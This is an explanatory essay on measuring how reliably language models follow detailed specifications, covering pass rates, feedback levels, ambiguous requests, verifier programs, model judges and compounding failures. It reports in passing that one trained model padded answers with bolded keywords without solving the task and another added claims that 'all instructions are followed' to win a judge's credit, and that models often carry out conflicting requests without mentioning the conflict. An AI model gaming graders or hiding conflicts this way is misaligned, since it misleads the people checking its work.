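# How reliably language models follow detailed specifications, with and without human correction

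## Specifications, compliance and human correction

A language model is a computer program that writes text by continuing the text it has received. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing until it can compute which words are likely to come next. Further training, called instruction tuning, makes it conversational. *Evaluating LLMs for Hardware Design and Test* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2024) describes this change as a move from guessing the next word to taking in a whole request and composing a complete reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. Much of the work people give these models has requirements, such as a word limit, a file format, a company's rule book or a list of functions that a circuit must perform. How often the output meets all of the requirements and how much correction it takes to get there are separate questions, and their answers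 can differ widely.

The text that goes into a model is its prompt. In a chat product the prompt is a list of messages, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave, sorts them by origin: some come from the developer of an application, some from its user, some from the model itself and some from software tools. A correction is one more message on the list. The model writes again with the comment in view, while its trained parameters stay as they were. (The phrase "human feedback" also names a training method, which does change the parameters.)

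### Five constraints on a water bottle

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a model to describe a steel water bottle, and sets these conditions:

1. The text has 60 to 80 words.
2. It contains the words "insulated" and "leakproof".
3. It opens with one sentence, and three bullet points follow.
4. The tone is friendly.
5. It does not claim that the bottle is unbreakable.

The five conditions together are the specification. Each is a constraint that an output either meets or breaks, and an output complies when it meets all five. A program can count the words, but a reader or another model has to judge the tone.

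Suppose the model returns a charming description of 95 words. It has the right words in the right layout and makes no false promise, and customers might well prefer it to anything the owner would have written. But it is too long to comply, and if the shop's page template cuts every description at 80 words, the last bullet point will break off mid-sentence. A dull 70-word text that met the other four conditions would comply. Quality is separate from compliance, and a reader who is enjoying the prose can easily miss a broken condition.

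There are two common ways to turn this into a number. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the output meets, here four out of five, or 80%. The task-level pass rate is the share of tasks on which the output meets every constraint at once, and the 95-word description contributes nothing to it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, a test of instruction following in conversations, write the rule as a product. Each constraint *j* has a verifier, *v<sub>j</sub>*, which returns 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it does not, and for the bottle

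pass = *v*<sub>1</sub> × *v*<sub>2</sub> × *v*<sub>3</sub> × *v*<sub>4</sub> × *v*<sub>5</sub> = 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.

A single zero is enough to sink the task.

The constraint-level rate (the share of constraints met) and the task-level rate (the share of outputs that meet every constraint) don't determine each other. Suppose a model writes ten descriptions, each with five constraints. If every description breaks one constraint, the constraint-level rate is 80% and the task-level rate is zero. If a second model writes eight perfect descriptions and two that break every constraint, both rates are 80%. Someone who publishes the descriptions without reading them would much rather have the second model. An editor who reads every draft might be content with the first, because each draft needs only one repair.

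### Levels of help

The owner may also send the 95-word draft back, with anything from no feedback to the finished sentence.

| Level of help | What follows the first attempt | For the water bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | The 95-word draft stands |
| Tool feedback | A program's error message or test result | A word counter returns "95 words, limit 80" |
| Vague human hint | A comment on the kind of problem | "Something is off with the length" |
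| Precise human diagnosis | The place of the fault and the way to repair it | "Drop the second sentence of the last bullet" |
| A person writes part of the answer | Finished text | The owner rewrites the last bullet herself |

In a 2023 experiment on circuit design, Blocklove and colleagues graded human help on nearly the same scale and counted a conversation as a failure once a person had to write any of the code. This cutoff is sensible because any code a person writes makes the result partly their own work.

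The ladder ranks help by how much effort it requires from a person, not by how much information it gives the model. The word counter's message is more exact than the vague hint, even though it takes none of a person's time. However, the counter cannot check tone, and no simple program will reliably catch a subtle paraphrase of "unbreakable". Tool feedback therefore covers only the constraints that the tests can check. A precise diagnosis can cover any constraint, but to write one the owner must check the draft, find the fault and work out the repair, which leaves the model little to do beyond typing.

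This is why a pass rate means little unless it is reported with the level of help the model received. Suppose the owner orders 100 descriptions and 50 comply on the first attempt. Feedback from the word counter and a few similar checks fixes 20 more, vague hints fix another 10 and precise diagnoses another 15. She rewrites the last five herself. The pass rate is then 50%, 70%, 80% or 95%, depending on how much help is allowed. A figure of 100% would include the five she rewrote. The recovery rate, meaning the share of failed first attempts that succeed after feedback, is 45 out of 50, or 90%, if all feedback short of rewriting counts. A high recovery rate helps only someone who intends to work with the model and correct it.

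More and more work falls into that second group. OpenAI's document notes that some developers pass a model's output straight to another application, which typically requires a precise format, so a misplaced bracket can stop it. When the first reader is a person, a fault may get further before anyone notices it. Blocklove and colleagues note that a missed hardware bug costs more the later in a product's life it is found. The bottle is a milder case of the same problem. If nobody reads the description before it goes live, a customer will be the one to discover that the bottle is not unbreakable.

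### When the specification is at fault

The owner's requests so far have been clear and possible, but people's requests often aren't, and a failing grade may then be the fault of the specification. A specification can be ambiguous, meaning its wording allows more than one reasonable reading, as "keep it short" does. It can be incomplete, as when the owner has a rule about unbreakable bottles but forgets to mention it. It can also be contradictory, as when she asks for 60 to 80 words at the top of the request and at least 100 at the bottom.

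*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the first two faults affect agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a command line. It used 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio, each in seven versions. One version was complete, and each of the other six left the goal, the background information or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for 20,160 runs in all. The grading always used the complete specification, including rules that the agent had never seen.

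With the complete version, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. When the goal was missing, they finished only 13.8% of runs. When the constraints were missing, they finished 77.5% but kept to the constraints in only 4.7%, and no run did both. When the constraints were ambiguous, they finished 72.3% and kept to the constraints in 46.6%. A missing constraint is therefore harder to notice than a missing goal, because the work still looks finished.

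The 4.7% figure measures the effect of leaving a rule out of the specification, and is weak evidence of whether agents obey the rules they receive. An agent that never received a rule has complied with the specification it was given. Huang and colleagues had also included restricted tools in the tasks, which reached protected information or acted outside the rules, so a violation was always easy to commit. They therefore advise users to state the permitted operations and data access first, since agents rarely ask when constraints are unclear. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule when nothing in the request hints that it exists. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question the agents did ask had led to a run with complete information, success would have risen by 24.1 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 where the constraints were missing.

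A difficult specification is easy to mistake for a contradictory one. The grading instructions in *SEIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, count a specification as contradictory only if no possible output could satisfy all of it. A request for one sentence in three paragraphs is contradictory, while a tight word limit is only difficult. If the shop owner adds "unbreakable" to her list of required words and keeps her ban on claiming that the bottle is unbreakable, a sentence beginning "No bottle is unbreakable, but" satisfies both conditions, so a model that gave up would have failed to follow a specification that can be met.

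Models can often recognise a contradiction in a request when asked to look for one, but they often fail to mention it when asked only to carry out the request. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 writing and planning requests with several kinds of constraint and added conditions that conflicted with the existing ones. One request, for example, demanded an email of exactly five sentences and later asked for at least ten. Asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an F1 score of 87.3%, a measure that falls both when a model misses conflicts and when it raises false alarms. When the models were instead told to carry out requests containing one or two conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the conflicts in 45% of cases, more than any other model tested. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, went ahead without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases.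 Responses that didn't mention a conflict tended to satisfy whichever constraint came later, so a user who had forgotten the earlier one would have no reason to suspect a problem.

These models are no longer the newest, and such rates may have changed, but later work has found the same behavior. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases, too few to estimate a rate, in which an instruction depended on a verb with two practical meanings, such as "finalize". No model pointed this out to the user, even where the action could be irreversible. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the whole task description with "xxxx". The models could reply with a question, but they still sometimes carried on with ordinary actions.

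*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses to an unclear request into asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of having noticed. The last is the bad one, and the choice between the other two depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Asking the owner what she means by "friendly" would waste her time, because she can reject a draft in seconds. A wrong guess about which files to delete could do more harm. OpenAI's 2025 document takes a similar approach. It says a model should make a safe guess where possible, stating assumptions and asking questions "as appropriate", but should avoid trivial questions and take more care where a misunderstanding could do irreversible harm. When a model cannot fulfil an instruction, it should say so openly and follow the rest, or decline if there is no way to proceed. OpenAI revised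 the document in October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more weight on understanding intentions where instructions give no guidance. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the new text also says a model should answer an ambiguous request in a way that covers every reading, if possible. For the owner with two word limits, that could mean one description of 70 words and another of 110, with a line explaining why there are two.

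Getting models to ask for clarification is easier than getting them to ask only when they should. In a study by He and colleagues, a prompt told models to look for conflicts and request clarification. GPT-4o then asked for clarification on about 96% of the requests that contained a conflict and about 40% of those that didn't. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also found that prompted models either asked every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training seems to work better. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, a model trained to prefer questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

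This makes pass rates harder to interpret. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, nobody replied to the agents' questions, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask was recorded as not finishing. A fair test of compliance needs specifications that a model can satisfy as written. To ensure this, Xu and colleagues never combine certain constraints with others. For example, an instruction to answer with one of four options and no explanation leaves no room for a minimum word count. They also have a strong model attempt each candidate task up to eight times, and keep the task only if at least one attempt meets every constraint. This filtering removes contradictions but is less effective against ambiguity, because a task with two readings can pass if the strong model happens to choose the one the grader uses. It also removes tasks that are possible but too hard for the strong model, so the scores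 are probably somewhat higher than they would be on everything people could reasonably ask.

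## How an output is checked against its specification

The shop owner can check a description with a word counter and a human reader, or use a model in place of the reader. She could check a piece of software by running it. Each of these methods sometimes fails an output that complies (a false rejection) and sometimes passes one that doesn't (a false acceptance). A published pass rate is usually affected by both kinds of error.

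### Verifier programs and IFEval

A verifier program needs only the response and the settings of one constraint (such as "at most" and "80 words") to check whether the response meets it. It takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same text. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built IFEval, a test that grades responses only with such programs. They considered human grading slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and model grading limited by the ability of the grading model. So they used only 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, including word counts, required and forbidden words, the number of bullet points, the language of the response and a ban on commas.

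IFEval has 541 prompts. Zhou and colleagues made them by adding one to three random constraints to a plain request such as "write an essay". They used a model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. Without the rephrasing, a model might do well simply because it handles one particular wording well.

Even simple constraints have awkward cases. Suppose an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold. In Markdown, the notation that most chat models use for formatting, bold text has asterisks around it, so a program looking for the exact line won't find it. IFEval therefore has two scores. The strict score checks the response as it stands. For the loose score, the program can strip out the asterisks, drop the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and drop the last line (often "Hope it helps.").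 Using none, some or all of these changes gives eight versions of the response *r*, and one success is enough:

*v*<sub>loose</sub>(*r*) = max { *v*(*t*<sub>1</sub>(*r*)), …, *v*(*t*<sub>8</sub>(*r*)) }.

Loose scoring removes some false rejections but adds some false acceptances. If the first line of the 95-word bottle description is 20 words long, the loose check deletes it, counts the remaining 75 words and passes the text, even though the shop's page still cuts off the last bullet. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

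A more basic complaint is that people may not care about the constraints a program can count. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, give the example of IFEval's limit on the number of words in capital letters. Their own test uses marketing emails, product reviews and company memos, with rules closer to what a business might set, such as sentences of no more than 25 words. But programs still check many of these rules, and they often have to measure a stand-in. "Accessible", for example, is measured as a Flesch Reading Ease score between 70 and 80. That score depends on the length of sentences and words, so a muddled paragraph can pass if these are short.

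### Why IFBench added 58 constraint types

By 2025, small models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that many models had learned to satisfy IFEval's 25 constraint types without learning to follow constraints in general. Developers had good reason to train on those types, and the technical report for one model, Nemotron-4 340B, described doing so. A high IFEval score may therefore not show that a model can follow other kinds of constraint.

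Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new constraints for a test called IFBench. Some came from users, and others from the researchers' own list of basic skills. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every *N*th word to be in French. The researchers added the constraints to 300 previously unpublished requests from real users, and people checked that each request and constraint made sense together. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

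The team also released 29 further constraint types for training. None of them appear in the test, so developers could train on them without making the test invalid. The team's experiments suggest that the numbers in the constraints also need to differ between training and test. A model trained on limits such as "at most *N* sentences" with one range of *N* did worse on a different range than a model trained on that range, so part of what the first model had learned was the numbers themselves.

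IFBench kept both strict and loose scoring, and the choice between them can matter a good deal. Xu and colleagues ran seven open-weight models on it for a 2026 study, and Qwen3.5 27B beat Gemma 4 12B by 44.0% to 37.0% under strict scoring but only 44.7% to 43.0% under loose scoring. Most of the strict-scoring lead came from introductions, sign-offs and asterisks, which hardly matter to someone reading the output but matter a lot to someone feeding it into another program.

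The checking programs have faults of their own. Xu and colleagues left out four of IFBench's constraint types, including one for nested bullet points whose checker fails any response with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, even if the asterisk is only there to make a word bold. After they updated their checkers to the latest IFBench code, three unchanged answers that had previously passed now failed. A hard constraint can also make a working checker look broken. Twelve models failed all 369 of their attempts to write a story of 26 sentences beginning with A to Z in order, but two Gemini models succeeded in 6 of their 62 attempts.

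### Where a verifier and a reader disagree

One of Xu and colleagues' conversations shows how narrow the margin can be. A user is working on a poem and asks that the last word of each sentence become the first word of the next. In the final message the user asks for a version that feels timeless and elegant. Claude Opus 4.6 writes four sentences, which gives the verifier three joins to compare:

- "blessing" and "Blessing" match.
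- "sea" and "Sea-light" don't match.
- "hush" and "Hush" match.

One mismatch breaks the constraint, and the whole task fails. The person who asked for the poem might well hear "sea" twice and think the chain intact. A stricter reader would fail the poem, as the program does, because "Sea-light" is a different word. The program checks only the wording, while the lenient reader considers the constraint's purpose, which is probably the better guide for a poem. The program's result would be right if the lines were clues in a word game that checked each link automatically.

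A program that counts keywords, highlights and words can also pass a response that any human reader would reject at a glance. Pyatkin and colleagues print an example from a model they had trained too hard on constraints. The prompt asked for a solution to a maths problem about the best discount for a flower shop, in at least 972 words, with several required keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never attempted the problem.

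*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, deals with this by giving zero to any response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it meets. That would catch the flower shop example, but it also brings back judgements about coherence, which are the sort that verifiers were meant to avoid.

### Finding the answer in the response

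A checker must first find the answer in the model's output. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a test may tell them to put the final text between answer tags. A program then extracts the text between the tags. Suppose a model writes 200 words of reasoning about the water bottle, including a reminder not to say "unbreakable", and then a flawless 70-word description, but omits the tags. The program then has no tagged text to extract.

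| Constraint | Description alone | Nothing extracted | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 words | Met | Not met | Not met (270 words) |
| "Insulated" and "leakproof" | Met | Not met | Met |
| One sentence, then three bullets | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Friendly tone | Met | Nothing to judge | Depends on the judge |
| No claim to be unbreakable | Met | Met, by an empty text | A simple word search fails it |

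Depending on the grading, the same description meets five constraints, one, or perhaps two. Many tests would credit it with none. Xu and colleagues, for example, count an empty response as a failure of the whole task, so under such a rule a model that leaves out the tags fails every constraint. Whether that is fair depends on what the tags are for. If they are part of the specification because another program needs them, leaving them out is a real failure. If they exist only for the grader's convenience, the score no longer measures how well the model followed the specification.

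Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models and scored the whole response when the tags were missing, which is the more forgiving rule. Twelve models used the tags at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro used them in 73% of responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47%. When the tags were missing, reasoning could end up in the text that the verifiers checked. This might partly explain why Gemini came third on the task-level pass rate, with 39.4%, but eleventh on the constraint-level rate, with 42.1%. Llama 3.1 405B met more constraints, 46.4%, but completed 12.4% of tasks. A model would produce a pattern like Gemini's if its responses either passed outright or failed nearly every constraint, and missing tags are one way to fail nearly every constraint. Vasileva's explanation, that models differ in how much their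 failures cluster, is compatible with this.

Sometimes a model's output contains no answer to extract. With its reasoning switched on and one common way of choosing words, Qwen3.5 9B repeated itself until it ran out of space on 907 (73%) of Xu and colleagues' 1,245 program-checked tasks. With the settings its developer recommends, this happened on 2.1%. Someone who saw only the score from the first settings would have concluded that the model was very bad at following instructions.

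### Rubrics graded by people or models

For constraints that no program can check, the usual tool is a rubric. A grader reads the request and the response, then answers a list of yes-or-no questions, ideally with a reason for each answer. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a developer's instructions limit a social media assistant's knowledge to early 2023 and require it to admit this when asked about later trends. When asked what is popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently gives the latest advice. A grader has to read the response to notice the missing admission, whereas a program can confirm that it has an emoji.

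*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the main test with rubrics written by people. Experts wrote its 1,645 prompts, of which 402 are single complicated requests, 736 are conversations in which earlier instructions still apply, and 507 test standing instructions from a developer. The person who wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric of up to 20 criteria, which reduces the risk that the grader checks for something the user never asked for. Other people then reviewed the rubric. The experts kept only prompts on which an existing model had failed, so the test is deliberately harder than ordinary use.

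AdvancedIF passes a response only if it meets every criterion in a rubric. One rubric, for a response about hiking trails, has seven criteria, including whether the response recommends five to eight hikes, whether each header is bold, italic and underlined, and whether the hikes run from shortest to longest. A human grader found that one response met six of the seven but had headers that were only bold, so it fails. On the test itself, OpenAI's o3-mini does the grading. By its grading, GPT-5 met every criterion on 77.9% of tasks, averaged over the test's three categories.

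Compared with human verdicts on individual criteria, o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.723 as a grader. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model given the same grading instructions, scored 0.515, and a version that Meta trained specially for grading scored 0.728. The better judges are therefore usable, but some way from interchangeable with a person. F1 combines two kinds of error, failing a criterion that was met and passing one that was not, which have different effects when a response must meet every criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a response has met, and its mistakes are independent, a response that meets all seven of its criteria passes with probability 0.98<sup>7</sup>, or about 87%. Wrongly passing a criterion changes the result only if the judge misses every criterion that the response broke, which is most likely when it broke just one.

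Unlike a word counter, a judge can also be swayed by a response's claims about itself. When He and colleagues trained a model against a judge, they found that the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave it credit. The team added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-praise and one against responses that break off before the end, and report that this solved the problem.

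A judge may also lack the information it needs. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, describes a test of office work in which the model judges see the finished document but not the files it cites. They are instructed to check that a citation is present, specific and well formed, so an invented one could pass. In the company's test of legal work, by contrast, a panel of three judges grades each document and a further check compares it with the source files. If the document contains one serious invention, the model gets no credit for the task.

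### What happens when the judge changes

Xu and colleagues measured how much a score depends on the judge. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B grade the same saved responses from 14 models to 1,471 tasks with rubrics. Programs checked about a fifth of the criteria, so only results on the rest could differ between judges. The average task-level pass rate was 68.1% with Claude as judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. For individual models, the highest and lowest scores differed by 5.0 to 8.7 points. Yet the judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 (1 means identical rankings).

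Agreement on single criteria was weaker than it looks. On the criteria they graded, Claude and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict 94.5% of the time, but since about 90% of criteria pass whoever is judging, they would have agreed about 85% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this by asking how much of the possible agreement beyond luck the judges achieved:

κ = (0.945 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) ≈ 0.63.

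Agreement was only moderate across the three pairs of judges, with kappa between 0.53 and 0.64. The pair with the highest agreement still differed on about one criterion in 18. These disagreements probably average out over thousands of criteria, which would explain the stable ranking, but they can still affect the verdict on a single document.

Judges might also favour their own work. GPT-OSS scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did on average, but it raised the scores of two unrelated weak models by even more, so Xu and colleagues read this as a tendency to score towards the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 is a harder case because it wrote the tasks, judged the outputs and came first. The other two judges also ranked it first, so favouritism as a judge is unlikely to explain its lead, but the tasks themselves might have suited it.

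When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings barely changed. A five-point difference between two models is therefore some evidence that one is better if the same judge graded both, but very weak evidence if the scores come from different reports.

### Test suites for code

Code allows a third kind of check because it can be run. A test suite runs the program on prepared inputs or in a prepared environment and compares the result with the expected one. Each test passes or fails, and a failure usually comes with a message about what went wrong.

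Suppose the shop owner orders a function that cuts any description to its first 80 words and leaves shorter ones alone. Her suite tries texts of 95, 80 and 70 words. A function that crashes on an empty description passes all three tests, because no test tries one. Another function returns exactly the right words with a stray space at the end, and fails because the suite compares character by character, though the specification never mentioned spaces. A test suite is really a second specification, and it makes errors wherever it differs from the first. (If the same model writes both the program and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in both.)

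Current benchmarks try to guard against both errors. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, is a repaired edition of an earlier benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, which also lists the company's other tests, describes fixes to the instructions and environments so that agents no longer lose marks for faults in the test. FrontierCode 2.0 guards against false acceptance by combining test suites with a rubric and a model judge. It is meant to assess whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, and tests alone can't establish that because code can pass them all and still be something nobody wants to maintain.

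Tests that check only for the requested result can miss damage an agent does along the way. So AutomationBench, in which agents work across simulated business software, checks both objectives and guardrails. Objectives are conditions that must become true by the end, while guardrails are conditions that are true at the start and must stay true. In Artificial Analysis' version, an agent that breaks any guardrail scores zero, even if it meets every objective.

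### What saturation shows

A test is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to the maximum, or to one another, to distinguish the models. IFEval has been saturated for some time. LLM Stats' *IFEval* page lists scores for 64 models, and the highest, 95.0%, belongs to Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model.

After about a year, IFBench also no longer separates the leading models well. Artificial Analysis runs 294 of its prompts five times each, and the leading scores are 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, a gap of about one prompt. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its overall index for this reason, though it still publishes the results. MiniMax-M3 scored 44 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, so a high rank on IFBench is weak evidence of a model's general ability.

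A score of 83.3% means that models still fail to follow the specification in about one attempt in six, although checker errors may account for some of those failures. The high scores also apply only to the kinds of constraint in the test. Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on IFEval, averaged over strict and loose scoring, and 51.4% on AdvancedIF. He and colleagues trained it further, which raised its AdvancedIF score by 6.7 points and its IFEval score by 0.1. IFEval, the older test, had almost no room left to show the improvement that AdvancedIF measured.

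Part of the gap between 89.9% and 51.4% comes from how the tests are built. IFEval has about one and a half constraints per prompt by Purpura and colleagues' count, while AdvancedIF has six to ten criteria and its prompts were chosen for difficulty. Newer tests are even more demanding. GDP.pdf has questions about long professional documents, and an answer gets credit only if it meets every expert-written criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 33.2%. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but the score is harder to interpret as a measure of compliance because a model can also fail by misreading a footnote.

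## Many requirements in one request

Models score lower on tests with many criteria per task partly because each criterion is another chance to fail. A model that seldom misses any particular criterion can still miss at least one out of twenty on most tasks.

### How small failure rates compound

Suppose a model meets each of the shop owner's five constraints 95% of the time. Suppose also that its failures are independent, meaning that breaking one constraint makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. Out of 100 descriptions, about 95 have the right length. About 95% of those, or 90, also contain the two required words, and about 95% of those 90 also have the right layout. Each constraint removes a twentieth of whatever is left. For *k* constraints, each met with probability *p*,

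P(all *k* met) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p<sup>k</sup>*.

| Constraints | All met, at 95% each | All met, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

If the owner expands her list to twenty rules, about two in three descriptions will break at least one. For 95% of descriptions to follow all twenty, the model would have to follow each rule 99.7% of the time.

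Real constraints differ in difficulty, and the hardest one does the most to lower the chance of meeting them all. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested GPT-4o on one constraint at a time. The model included required keywords in 98% of responses, avoided forbidden ones in 95%, followed a bullet-point instruction in 88% and a sentence-count instruction in 73%. Multiplying these rates, which assumes the failures are independent, gives about a 60% chance of satisfying all four together, or 82% without the sentence count.

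The table's 60% success rate for ten constraints, each met 95% of the time, assumes that failures are independent. If the failures always occur on the same outputs, the model meets all ten constraints 95% of the time. If they never overlap, each constraint fails on a different 5% of outputs, and the model meets all ten only 50% of the time. Only measurement can show where real models fall between these extremes.

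### One to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva measured this with a test called Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which has 36 types of constraint, ranging from avoiding a given word to writing sentences whose lengths read the same forwards and backwards. For each request, a generator picks one to twelve types, rejects incompatible combinations, shuffles the constraints and adds them to a short writing task. One example with four constraints asks for an essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, has no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

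Programs do all the grading. The settings, such as the range of word limits, stay the same however many constraints a request has, so the long requests don't also have harsher limits. Fifteen models attempted 4,527 requests each, which produced 369,753 checks of single constraints. Of these, 55,645 came from deliberately impossible requests. On the rest, two curves fit the average results:

constraint-level rate = 72.0% × 0.922<sup>*k*−1</sup>

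task-level rate = e<sup>−0.376*k*</sup> + 0.003

According to the first curve, models meet a single constraint 72% of the time, and each additional constraint multiplies the share of constraints met by 0.922. Vasileva fitted this curve to requests with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. In the second curve, each additional constraint multiplies the task-level rate by about 0.69.

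| Constraints | Constraint-level rate (fitted) | Task-level rate (fitted) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 69% |
| 2 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 56% | 23% |
| 8 | 41% | 5% |
| 12 | 29% | 1% |

With one constraint, the two rates measure the same thing, and the small difference in the first row comes from fitting the curves separately. The measured rates at eight constraints were 40.7% for individual constraints and 5.7% for whole tasks.

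Compounding therefore explains only part of the decline. Models also meet each constraint less often when a request contains more of them, so both *p* and *p<sup>k</sup>* fall.

The averages hide large differences between models. Vasileva recorded the smallest number of constraints at which each model completed fewer than half of its tasks:

| Constraints | Models that first fall below half |
|---|---|
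| 7 | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 | Claude 4.7 Opus |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 3 | Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 235B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, Grok 4.1 |
| 1 | Kimi K2.6 |

Vasileva concludes that models stop following instructions reliably beyond five or six constraints, but this describes only the top two models. Twelve of the fifteen already scored below 50% with three or fewer constraints.

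Some of these failures have little to do with handling many requirements at once. Refusals count as failures, and they made up about half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on requests that were possible to fulfill, compared with fewer than 1% of the Llama models' failures on such requests. Missing answer tags also lowered some models' scores.

Output limits also affected the results. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), and some used them for reasoning. When Vasileva raised the limit to 16,384, Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second, and with a higher limit DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half at five constraints instead of three. A failure affects the user whatever its cause, but the table probably understates how many constraints some of these models can handle.

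### Why the result is 5.7% and not 0.08%

If every model met 40.7% of constraints and failures were independent, models would complete about 0.075% of eight-constraint tasks (0.407<sup>8</sup>). The measured share is 76 times higher.

Much of the discrepancy comes from averaging strong and weak models before multiplying. Suppose one model meets 90% of constraints and another meets 10%. Their average is 50%, which would give a completion rate of 0.5<sup>8</sup>, or 0.4%, on tasks with eight constraints. But the strong model completes 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%, of its tasks and the weak one almost none, so together they complete about 22%.

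The same correction applies to Vasileva's fifteen models. Raising each model's constraint-level rate at eight constraints to the eighth power, and then averaging the results, gives about 1.5%. Three quarters of that comes from GPT-5.5, which met 80.2% of constraints. Averaging therefore explains a factor of 20 in the gap, and a factor of almost four remains unexplained.

With six constraints per task, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of them. If its failures were independent, it would have met all six in about 40% of tasks, but it did so in at least half. With five constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2%, which would mean completing about 33% of tasks if failures were independent, but it also completed at least half. Each model's failures must therefore cluster, so that some responses break several constraints and more responses than expected break none.

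Refusals and missing tags would have this effect. If a model fails every constraint on half of its tasks and meets 80% on the other half, it meets 40% overall. With eight constraints per task, it would meet all of them on 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or 17%, of the second half, which is 8.4% of all its tasks. The simple formula, 0.4<sup>8</sup>, gives 0.07%.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva tested whether constraints fail independently by measuring how strongly failures correlated within 601 pairs of constraint types. The measure, φ, is 0 when two types are unrelated and 1 when they always pass or fail together. To avoid a false correlation caused by hard requests with many constraints, Vasileva compared only requests with the same number of constraints and used the median across models.

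The average φ was 0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The strongest correlations had straightforward explanations. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic (the first letters of the sentences spell a word) had a φ of 0.50, because a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both. Only one pair had a φ below −0.05, so there are almost no pairs of constraints that a user could usefully combine to offset failure on one with success on the other.

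It is fair to describe two constraints as "nearly independent", but less so eight. In a standard statistical model of correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial), a language model that meets each of eight constraints half the time, with a correlation of 0.067 between every pair, meets all eight 1.5% of the time. If the constraints were independent, it would meet all eight only 0.4% of the time. Weak correlations between pairs add up, so *p<sup>k</sup>* is better as a pessimistic rule of thumb than as a forecast.

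The formula can be too optimistic when constraints conflict. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tested up to ten instructions at a time and found that growing tension and conflict between them was an important reason for the decline. Vasileva found almost no interference, but in tests whose generator had already discarded combinations that could not work, rejecting about 32% of draws at four constraints and 98% at twelve. A company that has added rules to a prompt for two years has probably never removed incompatible ones, so compounding and conflict may both reduce compliance.

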